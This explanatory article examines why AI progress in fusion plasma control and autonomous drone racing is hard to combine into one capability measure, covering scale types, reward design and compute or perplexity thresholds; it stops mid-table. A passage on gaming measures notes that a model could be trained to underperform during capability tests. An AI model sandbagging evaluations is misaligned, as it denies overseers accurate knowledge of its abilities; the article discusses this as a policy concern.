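# Why AI Progress in Unlike Domains Is Hard to Measure with a Single Number

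## What a single measure of AI capability would have to do

Researchers measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do by setting them tasks and scoring the results. This works reasonably well within one field, because researchers there use much the same tasks and units. It is harder across fields. AI has improved at flying drones, handling objects with robot arms, playing games and controlling nuclear fusion experiments, but each of these fields records results in its own way. Several groups publish, or want, a single number for overall AI capability, and some want governments to base rules on it.

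A single measure of AI capability would have to rank advances as different as drone racing and plasma control. In April 2025 a neural network, a program that acquires a skill through training instead of following hand-written rules, beat three human world champions in a drone race in Abu Dhabi. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues built the system at Delft University of Technology and describe it in *MonoRace* (2026). In fusion research, AI controllers have steered plasma, the hot charged gas in which fusion takes place, by adjusting the magnets that keep it off the reactor's walls.

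A drone race produces a time in seconds. A plasma experiment produces, among other things, the distance between the shape the operators asked for and the shape they got, and there is no conversion between the two. Comparison with people doesn't help much either. A racing drone can be compared with a champion pilot, but no human could steer a fusion plasma, since the magnets need adjusting thousands of times a second. Calling one achievement "greater" is also ambiguous, because the harder one need not be the more useful or the more dangerous. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a general problem, because AI has many attributes that overlap only in part, and the theoretical case for combining them, or even ranking them, can be weak.

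### Domains, frontiers and systems

A *domain* is a field of tasks that share a setting, a way of scoring success and a typical cause of failure. In drone racing, the setting is a track with gates, the score is a time and the typical cause of failure is a crash. A *bottleneck* is whatever limits progress in a domain at a given time, such as a shortage of data, an inaccurate simulator, the hardware or the cost of each trial. The bottleneck changes as researchers deal with it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems.

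The *domain frontier* is the best result any system has achieved in a domain. It can be far ahead of what good systems usually achieve. At the Abu Dhabi drone racing competition, where the organisers supplied the drones, the Delft network reached speeds of up to 100 km/h. Another team finished on the podium in several events with a system that reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the main time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

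A *capability profile* gives a separate score for each domain without combining the scores. It is the obvious alternative to a single number, but it leaves the reader to decide how much weight each domain should get.

A profile or a single number can describe either what one system can do across domains or how far the whole field has come, judged by the best system in each domain. The Delft network is an extreme specialist. The part that steers the drone has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and can only race. Even in racing, it came only third when four drones flew at once, because it had no way to avoid collisions. By contrast, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has scores on dozens of benchmarks.

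The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, chose to measure the field of AI as a whole. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* sets out nine five-level scales covering abilities such as language and social interaction. The ratings reflect the general state of the art, so any given system may lack some of the abilities that a rating credits to AI. A reader who takes a field-wide rating as a description of one machine will imagine a system that both races drones and runs reactors, which nobody has built. But using only the scores of the leading language models would leave out AI that races drones.

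### What the numbers allow

The type of scale determines which arithmetic makes sense. Placings in a race form an *ordinal* scale, which gives the order of finish but not the gaps between finishers. Second place may be a hundredth of a second behind first, or a minute. Averages of placings can therefore mislead. Suppose drone A finishes second in two races, while drone B finishes first and fourth. A's average placing is 2 and B's is 2.5, so A looks better. If the placings are instead converted to points, with 10 for a win, 4 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth, B leads by 11 to 8, even though the race results are the same and the points preserve the order of the placings.

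Temperature in degrees Celsius is an *interval* scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Averages are meaningful on this scale. The mean of 10°C and 20°C is 15°C, and averaging the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit gives 59°F, which is the same temperature. Percentage changes are not meaningful, because zero Celsius is only the point at which water freezes. Going from 10°C to 20°C is a 100% increase in the Celsius number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%.

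Speed is measured on a *ratio* scale, because zero speed means no motion. A drone at 100 km/h flies about 2.3 times as fast as one at 43.2 km/h, and the ratio is the same in miles per hour. Percentage gains and phrases like "ten times better" are meaningful only on a ratio scale.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens coined these names in the 1940s. His rule was to use only statistics whose conclusions still hold after a change from one legitimate unit to another, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates with inches and centimetres. He wrote that averaging rank orders was "of questionable propriety" (quoted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*). Not all statisticians accepted this. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that software designers had adopted the scheme while ignoring both the old objections to it and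 decades of newer work on data analysis. In practice, an average of ranks can be a useful summary. The rule matters more for claims about amounts, such as "progress has doubled", which are the claims people most want to make about AI.

A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for correct answers, since 20% is twice 10%, but not for capability. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that hardly anyone cares about the percentage for its own sake. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, and 100% seldom means mastery. The value of a gain also depends on the task. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a per cent of errors may be all that matters, whereas a machine that made scientific breakthroughs on even a small share of its attempts would already be transformative. Physical units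 have the same problem. Kilometres per hour are a ratio scale for speed, but a drone that flies twice as fast does not race twice as well.

Item response theory, a more elaborate method from educational testing, uses test results to estimate the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together, on one scale. Researchers disagree about whether equal distances on that scale represent equal differences in ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites some who treat the results as interval or ratio measurements, and others who reply that stretching the scale in any way that kept the order would fit the data equally well.

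None of this makes a common scale impossible. Temperature scales began with familiar reference points, the freezing and boiling of water, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that many units rest on this sort of agreement rather than on ground truth. Lewis is pessimistic about every current measure but allows that a theory might one day do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. The best argument for a single score is that a language model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. But this argument applies only to systems that can take the same tests. A drone-racing network and a plasma controller have never taken the same test and could not, so their results have no correlation for a single number to summarise.

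### Practice, simulation and the real machine

In physical domains a further complication comes in before anyone picks a scale, because much of the performance happens inside a computer. The Delft team used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Most versions of the Delft network earned reward for progress round the track, and all of them paid for crashing. (Language models go through reinforcement learning too, after a first stage called pretraining in which they learn to predict text.)

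A program that learns this way needs an enormous number of attempts, and nearly all the early ones are bad. Practicing on real drones would break more of them than any laboratory can afford, so the program practices in a *simulator*, another program that computes how the real equipment would respond to each action.

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a system trained in a simulator runs on physical equipment. One remedy is to vary the simulated physics at random during training, so that the network cannot come to depend on one version of it. The Delft team varied the physics heavily and still found that the gap depended on what they measured. Real completion times were close to the simulated average, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not correctly reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its own position from camera images.

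### Who wants one number

One reason to want a single measure is to spot acceleration. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own code. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is also known as pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This comparison is sound for prediction error, since equal steps in log-perplexity are equal amounts of error, but it does not show that capability is growing seven times as fast. Lewis compares prediction error with human reaction time, which can be measured exactly with a stopwatch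 but has only a weak link to intelligence.

Lawmakers also want a single measure because a threshold settles whom a law covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training a model, as a trigger for legal coverage. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a law that would combine the same figure with a test of company size. A company would meet that test with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in research spending.

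Training compute is easy to count, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger and some trained with much less pose a good deal. The Delft drone illustrates the same problem, although legislators wrote the 10²⁵-operation threshold for general-purpose models. The drone's steering network of 192 neurons beat world champions, and its training cannot have come anywhere near that threshold.

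Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, recommends that the government measure the strongest models with a unified metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Officials would then use the result to adjust how much computing power companies must devote to serving customers and to openly published safety research.

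A single measure would also have to allow comparisons between developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for perplexity as the common yardstick, and wants companies to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and perplexity is usually given per token. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, posted on the forum LessWrong the same day as Pachocki's proposal, Davidmanheim (2026) noted that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter fragments are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

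Compute and perplexity come from the training process, while other measures are based on what systems can do. A *composite index*, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmark scores into one number using a stated rule. A *task suite* is a collection of tasks chosen to represent a wider kind of work, with the results on a shared scale. One such scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. *Expert elicitation* uses a structured procedure to collect and combine specialists' judgements, and can cover abilities that have no adequate test.

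### Four questions for any measure

Four questions help tell a useful measure from a misleading one, and they apply to both a stopwatch and an index built from fifty benchmarks.

Anyone proposing a single measure of AI capability would have to define its unit, including what one additional point represents and whether the scale is ordinal, interval or ratio. The dispute over tokens is relatively easy to resolve because companies could agree to count characters instead, but there is no similar common unit for lap times and plasma shapes.

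Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Neither the loss nor the capability score measures how AI performs on a race track or in a reactor.

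A single measure of AI capability would have to give early warning of new abilities, but early warnings tend to be vague. A company can estimate the compute for a training run before the run begins, and Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but admits to not knowing what they will be. A benchmark for a specific skill is precise about the ability it tests, but a system can improve for a long time while still scoring zero, so the first visible gain may come late.

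A single measure of AI capability would have to be hard to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that perplexity can be gamed. A model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within a limit on perplexity, but it could still be extremely capable. Capability tests can also be gamed, because a company could train a model to underperform during tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, and suggests keeping some benchmarks private.

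Timed runs on a fixed track are harder to cheat on. The Abu Dhabi organisers also supplied the drones, banned outside positioning aids and stopped teams from measuring the track precisely. Even so, the Delft team found that its more aggressive networks flew faster and its cautious ones more reliably, so a table of best times favours teams that accept a higher risk of crashing.

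## Controlling plasma in fusion reactors

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which requires a plasma too hot for any solid container. A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma off its walls. One set of coils and an electric current flowing through the plasma make the field lines wind around the doughnut in a helix. Other coils drive that current and control the plasma's position and shape. Researchers run the machine in *discharges*, or shots, which often last only a few seconds.

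A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts up or down, the magnetic field that stretches it pulls it further in the same direction. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) stabilised a plasma at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne in which an uncorrected drift would have nearly tripled in under a millisecond. Losing control of the plasma can lead to a *disruption*, a sudden collapse of confinement. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the large tokamak that 35 nations are building.

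### From sensors to coils

A controller has to infer the plasma's edge from magnetic measurements because it cannot observe the edge directly. On TCV, the Lausanne machine, it reads 92 measurements: 34 from wire loops, 38 from magnetic probes, 19 of the currents in the control coils, and one of the difference between two of those currents. It then sends a voltage command to each of the 19 coils. It repeats this cycle 10,000 times a second, with 50 microseconds for the calculation each time.

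In the conventional design, engineers first calculate the coil currents that should produce the plasma they want. They then add separate feedback controllers for position and current, usually *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) ones. A PID controller corrects a quantity according to its present error, its accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. An outer loop estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic readings and further adjusts the coil currents. This works well, but a new plasma shape requires substantial new design work.

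### The TCV experiments of 2022

Degrave and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced most of this apparatus with one neural network and trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The simulator solves the equation that balances the plasma's pressure against the magnetic force on it, and tracks the currents in the coils and the vessel. It does not model how heat spreads through the plasma. Because the team could not know the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution in advance, they varied these between simulated runs. They also simulated the noise and delays of the real sensors and the quirks of the power supplies.

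The reward combined several errors, such as those in the plasma current and in the position of points along the boundary. A formula turned each error into a score between 0 and 1, then merged the scores into one, with extra weight on the worst. A run that entered a forbidden state, such as too much current in a coil, ended with a large penalty. The team also penalised states that the simulator was known to represent badly, so the network learned to avoid them.

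Training used two networks. The *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action, had a memory and about 718,000 parameters. The network that issues the commands had about 266,000 parameters, because it had to finish its calculation within 50 microseconds. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training generally took one to three days. The team then loaded the smaller network onto TCV without further tuning. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the network at a set time.

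Degrave and colleagues describe six main experiments on the real machine. In the first, the network raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and brought it back for a safe shutdown. The team considered errors of 5 kiloamperes (kA) in current and 2 cm in shape a reasonable target, and the typical errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. The method that reconstructs the plasma's boundary is accurate only to about 1 cm, so a difference of a few millimetres between two controllers would mean little. Four experiments with more elaborate shapes gave errors of 0.65 to 1.6 cm. In the sixth experiment, the network held two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds.

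None of these six involved a comparison with another controller. The team thought that existing methods could probably hold the droplets too, after much more design work. They stressed the saving in engineering effort, which measurements in centimetres do not capture.

### Avoiding tearing instabilities

Seo and colleagues worked on a different problem at DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. The magnetic field lines in a tokamak normally lie on nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion. In a *tearing instability*, the lines break and reconnect, the plasma loses energy it can't recover, and a disruption often follows. Raising the pressure helps fusion but eventually causes tearing.

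Physics simulations of tearing are too slow to use during a discharge. The team instead trained a neural network on records of past DIII-D discharges. It predicts the plasma's pressure 25 milliseconds ahead, along with a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of tearing, which they call *tearability*. A second network, the controller, then practised against these predictions. With β for the pressure on a standard normalised scale, T for the tearability and k for a threshold, its reward was:

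- β, if T is below k
- k − T, otherwise

With k at 0.5, the reward is 2 for a plasma with a pressure of 2 and a tearability of 0.4. If the tearability rises to 0.6, the reward is −0.1 whatever the pressure. The controller therefore learns first to keep the tearability below 0.5 and second to raise the pressure. It set only the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the upper part of the plasma. DIII-D's existing control system turned those choices into commands for individual coils and beams.

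The paper describes four real discharges under AI control and compares them with two under conventional control. One conventional discharge aimed for a pressure of 2.3, developed a tearing instability at 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. The other aimed for a more cautious 1.7 and stayed stable. The AI-controlled discharge with a threshold of 0.5 lasted to its planned end and achieved more pressure over time than the cautious discharge. The one with a threshold of 0.7 also lasted, though its tearability stayed near the limit from 3.5 seconds on.

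The other two disrupted. With a threshold of 0.2, the controller kept the beam power low. When an instability approached at about 5.5 seconds, the controller could not cut the power further because operators had set a minimum that was not part of its training. In the last case, the machine lost control of the plasma current for reasons unrelated to the AI, and the plasma later disrupted.

Seo and colleagues also compare discharges from the whole session before and after the AI took over. All but one of the earlier discharges disrupted, while only two of the later ones did. This comparison somewhat overstates the controller's benefit, because the earlier group includes discharges that tore before the AI had started. The tearability figures are also weak evidence, since they come from the same kind of model that supplied the controller's reward. Reaching the planned end without a disruption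 is a better test, but two or three discharges are too few to give a reliable rate.

### Controllers of 2025 and 2026

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used a neural network for direct magnetic control of the plasma in the DIII-D tokamak. The network takes raw signals from probes, loops and coils and commands 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second. It replaces both the reconstruction of the plasma's shape and the PID controllers that normally act on it. Training one controller took less than 24 hours on a small computer cluster. One controller then held a real plasma for 3 seconds, although no training episode had lasted more than one second.

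The error statistics cover the last 100 milliseconds of AI control in each of 11 discharges. For one of the later controllers, the boundary was in most cases less than 1.2 cm from its target on average. The target was a shape from an earlier discharge, and the statistics include no rival controller. The average also doesn't show the larger error at the *X-point*, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself. The X-point was typically 0.4 cm off horizontally but 4 cm off vertically.

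A direct comparison between a trained network and a conventional controller comes from EXL-50U, a compact tokamak operated by the Chinese company ENN. Its operators have reason to improve control, because 38% of the 251 discharges in one run disrupted, and the plasma escaping vertically caused 77% of those disruptions. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network for the single task of reading the plasma's height and setting the voltage on the coils that push it back.

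The network took over control of the plasma in more than ten real discharges. In seven of them, the team compared it with the machine's usual PID controller, which had run the same discharge for the preceding 100 milliseconds. The team chose a stretch when the plasma was steady for this comparison. Both controllers typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target on average, and the network used less coil voltage in all seven. In one discharge, the network kept running while operators ramped the current down, and its control visibly deteriorated.

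Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, replaced the physics simulator with a model of plasma behaviour trained on about 16,000 past DIII-D discharges. They trained the controller inside that model, which is called *offline* learning because the controller does not learn by experimenting on the machine. The controller's task was to make the plasma's rotation and electron temperature match target values that vary from the core to the edge.

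One obstacle was that a live controller gets noisier measurements than the archived ones, which researchers clean up afterwards. The team therefore trained a converter that makes archived data look like live data. In simulated tests with live-style data, the converter cut the penalty for errors in tracking rotation by more than half.

Sonker and colleagues then had two real discharges, one for rotation and one for temperature, and did not run a baseline controller on the machine. The typical rotation error was 27 km/s against an average target of 139 km/s. The typical temperature error was 0.72 kiloelectronvolts (keV, the usual unit of plasma temperature), about half the average target of 1.40 keV, though the plasma was already heating up sharply when the controller took over. The researchers present the two discharges as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence.

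Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested their controller only in simulation, on a machine the size of ITER. The controller adjusts plasma current, beam power and elongation (how tall the plasma is for its width). It has to hold both the plasma's stored energy and its *safety factor* at target. The safety factor measures how the magnetic field lines wind, and operators use it to judge stability. The controller brought both quantities within 5% of target in 85 of 100 cases.

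The team then swapped in two other physics models without retraining the controller, and the overall error rose from about 3.2% to about 4.3% with one and 5.3% with the other. This is encouraging evidence that the controller tolerates model error, but every model was a simulation, and the team didn't run the same test on any other controller. In another test, they added a false 50 megajoules (MJ) to the energy reading. The controller couldn't detect the false reading, so it steered the reading back to its target of 270 MJ, which left the true energy almost 50 MJ too low.

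### What limits progress

Machine time is the most obvious bottleneck. Sonker and colleagues describe access to DIII-D as "competitive and rare". Subbotin and colleagues designed their system to take over partway through a discharge, so that they could test it at the end without disturbing other scientists' experiments. With so few tests, it is hard to tell whether a controller's success is due to its quality or to luck.

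Simulators could make up for scarce machine time if they were accurate enough. Subbotin and colleagues attribute most of their remaining error to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real plasmas. But more accurate physics takes longer to compute, which slows training. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) favored speed by treating the plasma as a rigid object that moves without changing shape. Their controller still ran real discharges for up to 650 milliseconds.

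Sonker and colleagues tested several controllers in two learned simulators. A controller with memory tracked rotation better than one without it in the first simulator but worse in the second, so the ranking of the two designs depended on the simulator.

A network's response time limits what it can control. Guo and colleagues found their network too slow for the coils that stop the plasma from escaping vertically, so they left those coils to a PID controller. Xing and colleagues used a network to control the same coils on the same machine, so the limit depends on the design of the system.

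Finally, most of these controllers are specific to one machine. A new tokamak has different coils and sensors, so Degrave and colleagues' method would need a new simulator set-up and a newly trained network, though they were confident that the method itself would carry over. Subbotin and colleagues' controllers are even more limited, because each works with only one wiring arrangement of DIII-D's shaping coils, which engineers can change between experiments.

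### The missing human baseline

Researchers often compare AI systems with people, but "human level" has no clear meaning in plasma control because no person could adjust the magnets fast enough. A simple PID controller can, and that isn't considered a sign of intelligence.

The natural comparison is therefore with another automatic controller, and the quality of those controllers varies. On EXL-50U, the PID controller usually holds a plasma to within millimetres when the plasma rests against a solid surface. When a magnetic boundary keeps the plasma clear of the wall, the same controller commonly leaves swings of about 5 cm. A network that "beats PID" may have beaten a well-tuned controller or one that was performing poorly. Tokamaks also have no shared standard controller for comparison.

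People design the controllers, so a meaningful human comparison might give engineers and a training program the same new plasma shape and count the hours and failed discharges each needed. Degrave and colleagues claim that their method saves engineers effort, but the results they report from TCV are errors in shape and current.

### Why the measures do not combine

Researchers mostly report shape error, discharge length and whether the plasma avoided an instability. Even shape error, which looks the easiest to compare, ranks results differently once it is adjusted for machine size. The TCV network's error was 0.75 cm, smaller than the 1.2 cm at DIII-D, which is a much bigger machine. Relative to size, the TCV error is larger, at 2.9% of the chamber's half-width compared with about 1.8% of the plasma radius at DIII-D. The two teams also calculated their averages differently and over different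 parts of the discharge.

Discharge length depends heavily on the machine and the day's experimental plan. The Chinese tokamak EAST has sustained a plasma for 1,000 seconds, while an excellent controller on TCV may sustain one for only a second or two. Counts of avoided disruptions are hard to compare because background disruption rates differ. On JET, a large European tokamak, better operating methods cut the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%, according to a survey that Xing and colleagues cite. Ten consecutive discharges without a disruption would be unremarkable there but impressive on EXL-50U.

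Even with one machine and one task, the ranking of controllers can change with the measure used. Xing and colleagues tested their controllers on the same simulated manoeuvre and scored them in four ways. The table shows the scores for the PID controller, the network, and the network with an added correction for accumulated error. Lower is better in every column.

| Controller | Time to settle (ms) | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Largest deviation (mm) | Coil voltage (V) |
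|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 | 6.67 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| Network | 10 | 14.14 | 36.8 | 24.4 |
| Network with correction | 19 | 3.06 | 36.8 | 30.3 |

The plain network settles fastest and uses the least voltage, but its time-weighted error is more than twice that of the PID controller. The correction fixes this but uses more voltage. Xing and colleagues plotted the four measures on separate axes, in effect a small capability profile, and did not claim that the network was best on all of them.

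Even a plain success rate depends on what counts as success and on how many hard targets the testers include. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, simulated 1,024 start-ups of EAST, in which the controller had to raise the current and lift the plasma off the wall. It got the plasma off the wall in 86% of them and kept it off to the end in 58%. It kept the plasma off to the end in 73% of the start-ups with the lowest third of target currents, but in only 28% of those with the highest third.

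These researchers do reduce everything to a single number when they define the reward. Training requires one, and it works within a single project, but each team writes its own formula. Adishchev and colleagues let the worst error dominate theirs, because a plain weighted sum would allow the controller to sacrifice one goal for another.

Choi and colleagues multiplied a score for stored energy by a score for the safety factor. Their formula gives an error of 200 MJ in stored energy the same weight as an error of 2.0 in the safety factor. On the hardest targets, where current and beam power had usually reached their limits, the controller still tended to sacrifice the safety factor to keep the energy close to target. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the scaling of the two errors, which meant that a given percentage error in energy lowered the combined score more than the same percentage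 error in the safety factor.

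## Drone racing

Drone racing looks much easier to measure than plasma control, because it has a clock and human opponents. In first-person-view (FPV) racing, pilots fly small four-rotor drones through a course of square gates, wearing goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone. Autonomous drones fly the same kind of course without a pilot, usually with only onboard sensors and computers. Researchers have held contests for autonomous drones since 2016, so the field has a long record in one physical unit, metres per second.

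### Top speeds from 2016 to 2025

Bahnam and colleagues list the top speeds at the main events. The contests from 2016 to 2019 ran alongside IROS, a large annual robotics conference.

| Year | Event | Top speed (m/s) | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | IROS, Daejeon | 0.6 | Academic contest |
| 2017 | IROS, Vancouver | 0.7 | Academic contest |
| 2018 | IROS, Madrid | 2.0 | Academic contest |
| 2019 | IROS, Macau | 2.5 | Academic contest |
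| 2019 | AlphaPilot | 9.2 | Standard drones, $1 million prize |
| 2022 | Swift | about 22 | Laboratory track, stereo camera |
| 2025 | MonoRace, Abu Dhabi | 28.2 | Competition hall, single camera |

Top speed rose about 47-fold in nine years, but nearly everything else about the events changed too, so the increase doesn't mean drones became 47 times better at racing.

Two of the speeds are from 2019, and one is almost four times the other. The AlphaPilot organisers gave every team the same drone and offered far more money, and a gap that large within one year is probably due more to the event than to better software. The winning drone came from the Delft laboratory that later built MonoRace. It still couldn't beat a human pilot, as Pressman (2019) reported in *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million*.

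Swift, built by a University of Zurich team, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. Its top speed has been given as 22 m/s, but *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) recalculated it from recordings of the drone's position and got 19.4 m/s, compared with 21.5 m/s for the fastest human pilot on the same track. Swift still had the faster lap despite its lower top speed, at 5.11 seconds against 5.19.

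A drone also needs room to reach a high speed. Swift's track fitted into an area 30 metres square, while the Abu Dhabi track was 76 metres long and 18 wide. Some of the gain between 2022 and 2025 may come from longer straights.

Meanwhile, the rules on sensors became stricter. Swift carried a stereo camera, which judges distance from the difference between the views of its two lenses. Its developers also used *motion capture*, a ring of fixed cameras that tracks a drone to within millimetres, to train a correction for errors in Swift's perception, though Swift raced without motion capture. At Abu Dhabi, the rules banned outside positioning aids even during practice, and the drones had only one camera and an *inertial measurement unit* (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* compares these sensors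 to what a human pilot has.

The longer straights make the improvement from Swift to MonoRace look bigger than it was, and the stricter sensor rules make it look smaller. Nobody has measured either effect, so the 28% rise in top speed is a poor guide to how much the software improved.

### How MonoRace works

The Delft drone weighs 966 grams and carries two computers. The larger one processes images, and a small flight controller runs the motors. Each image goes through these steps:

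1. The camera takes 90 pictures a second. Software predicts where the two nearest visible gates should appear and keeps only that part of the picture, about 29% of it, so that the computer can keep up.
2. A neural network called GateNet marks the pixels that belong to a gate. The team trained it on 500 real pictures and 3,500 artificial ones, which they made by pasting distorted gates onto backgrounds such as warehouses and car parks.
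3. A program called QuAdGate fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes the corners from the points where the lines cross. A ragged outline therefore does little harm.
4. The size and location of every gate are known, so the positions of the corners in the picture determine where the camera must be. Corners from two gates at different distances give a better answer than corners from one.
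5. A *Kalman filter* keeps a running estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation. IMU readings update the estimate between pictures, and each usable sighting of a gate corrects it.

On the fastest successful flight, only 963 of 1,620 pictures contained enough corners for the fourth step. The rest of the time, the drone depended on its IMU and its last good estimate.

The control network then turns the estimate into a command for each of the four motors, 500 times a second. Its 24 inputs include the drone's position relative to the current gate and the direction of the next one. It has three layers of 64 neurons and about 10,000 parameters, compared with about 266,000 in the network that controlled the plasma at Lausanne. The Delft network commands the motors directly, whereas Swift's network set the total thrust and the rates of rotation, as a human pilot does, and a conventional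 controller converted these into motor commands.

The team spent much of its effort coping with faulty sensors. The accelerometer could measure up to 16 g (16 times the acceleration due to gravity), but hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that. The resulting false readings threw off the position estimate and caused several crashes. The team solved this by comparing the readings with a mathematical model of the drone and using the model's figure whenever the two differed by too much.

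The camera cable also bent under acceleration and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the pictures on ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its pictures corrupted. With 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid picture, got through one gate and hit the next.

### The 2025 knockout

The Abu Dhabi course had 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, and a race was two laps. The clock started when a drone first passed gate 1, so the launch didn't count. In the contest between people and machines, the Delft drone had three heats:

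| Round | Delft drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | no time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | no time |
| Final | no time | no time |

None of the three human opponents recorded a finishing time, and neither did the drone in the final. Bahnam and colleagues report that the drone won the final but do not explain how the organisers decided the winner.

DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, describes the result as the first time an AI-controlled drone beat a human pilot in an international competition. That is a fair account of the tournament, but the drone completed only two heats, and nobody finished behind it in either. The times are better evidence of its speed. The fastest time listed for a person in any knockout heat was 19.14 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than the drone's best.

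### Speed and reliability

The Delft team trained six control networks during the competition and named each after its fastest time in whole seconds, from M16 to M23. M16 holds the record of 16.56 seconds by the drone's own timing, or 16.59 by the organisers'. M23 was the most reliable and finished 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%). The team attributes most of M23's failures to development work or hardware.

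The difference comes largely from training. M23 received no extra progress reward for flying faster than 10 m/s. The team also varied most of the simulated drone's physical properties by up to 50% when training M23, but some of them by only 15 or 20% when training M16. All six networks finished about 90% of their runs in the simulator, so simulated tests alone would not have revealed the trade-off.

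The contest format determines whether a slow, reliable network is better than a fast, risky one. In the main time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest run counted. The winner, M17, finished five of its seven real flights. If each attempt had that chance of success, a team with three attempts would finish at least once about 98% of the time. In a knockout, a drone has to do well in every heat, and M17 would finish three heats in a row only about 36% of the time, compared with 69% for M23.

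M23 might still have lost the knockout, because three of the five listed human times were under 21 seconds. Seven flights are also too few to establish a success rate, especially since the accelerometer fault caused both of M17's crashes, and M17 finished all three of its flights after the team fixed the fault.

### Minchan Kim and the TII drone

Bosello and colleagues at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi ran a more controlled comparison, racing their drone against professional pilots, including the world champion Minchan Kim. The pilots flew copies of the drone with lead-filled replicas in place of the computer and stereo camera, so that both versions weighed the same. The races took place in two halls with different tracks, and only one hall had motion capture.

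| Hall | Pilot | Average lap (s) | Best lap (s) | Laps | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked | Kim | 4.71 | 3.84 | 196 | 5 |
| Tracked | Drone using motion capture | 4.44 | 4.39 | 21 | 0 |
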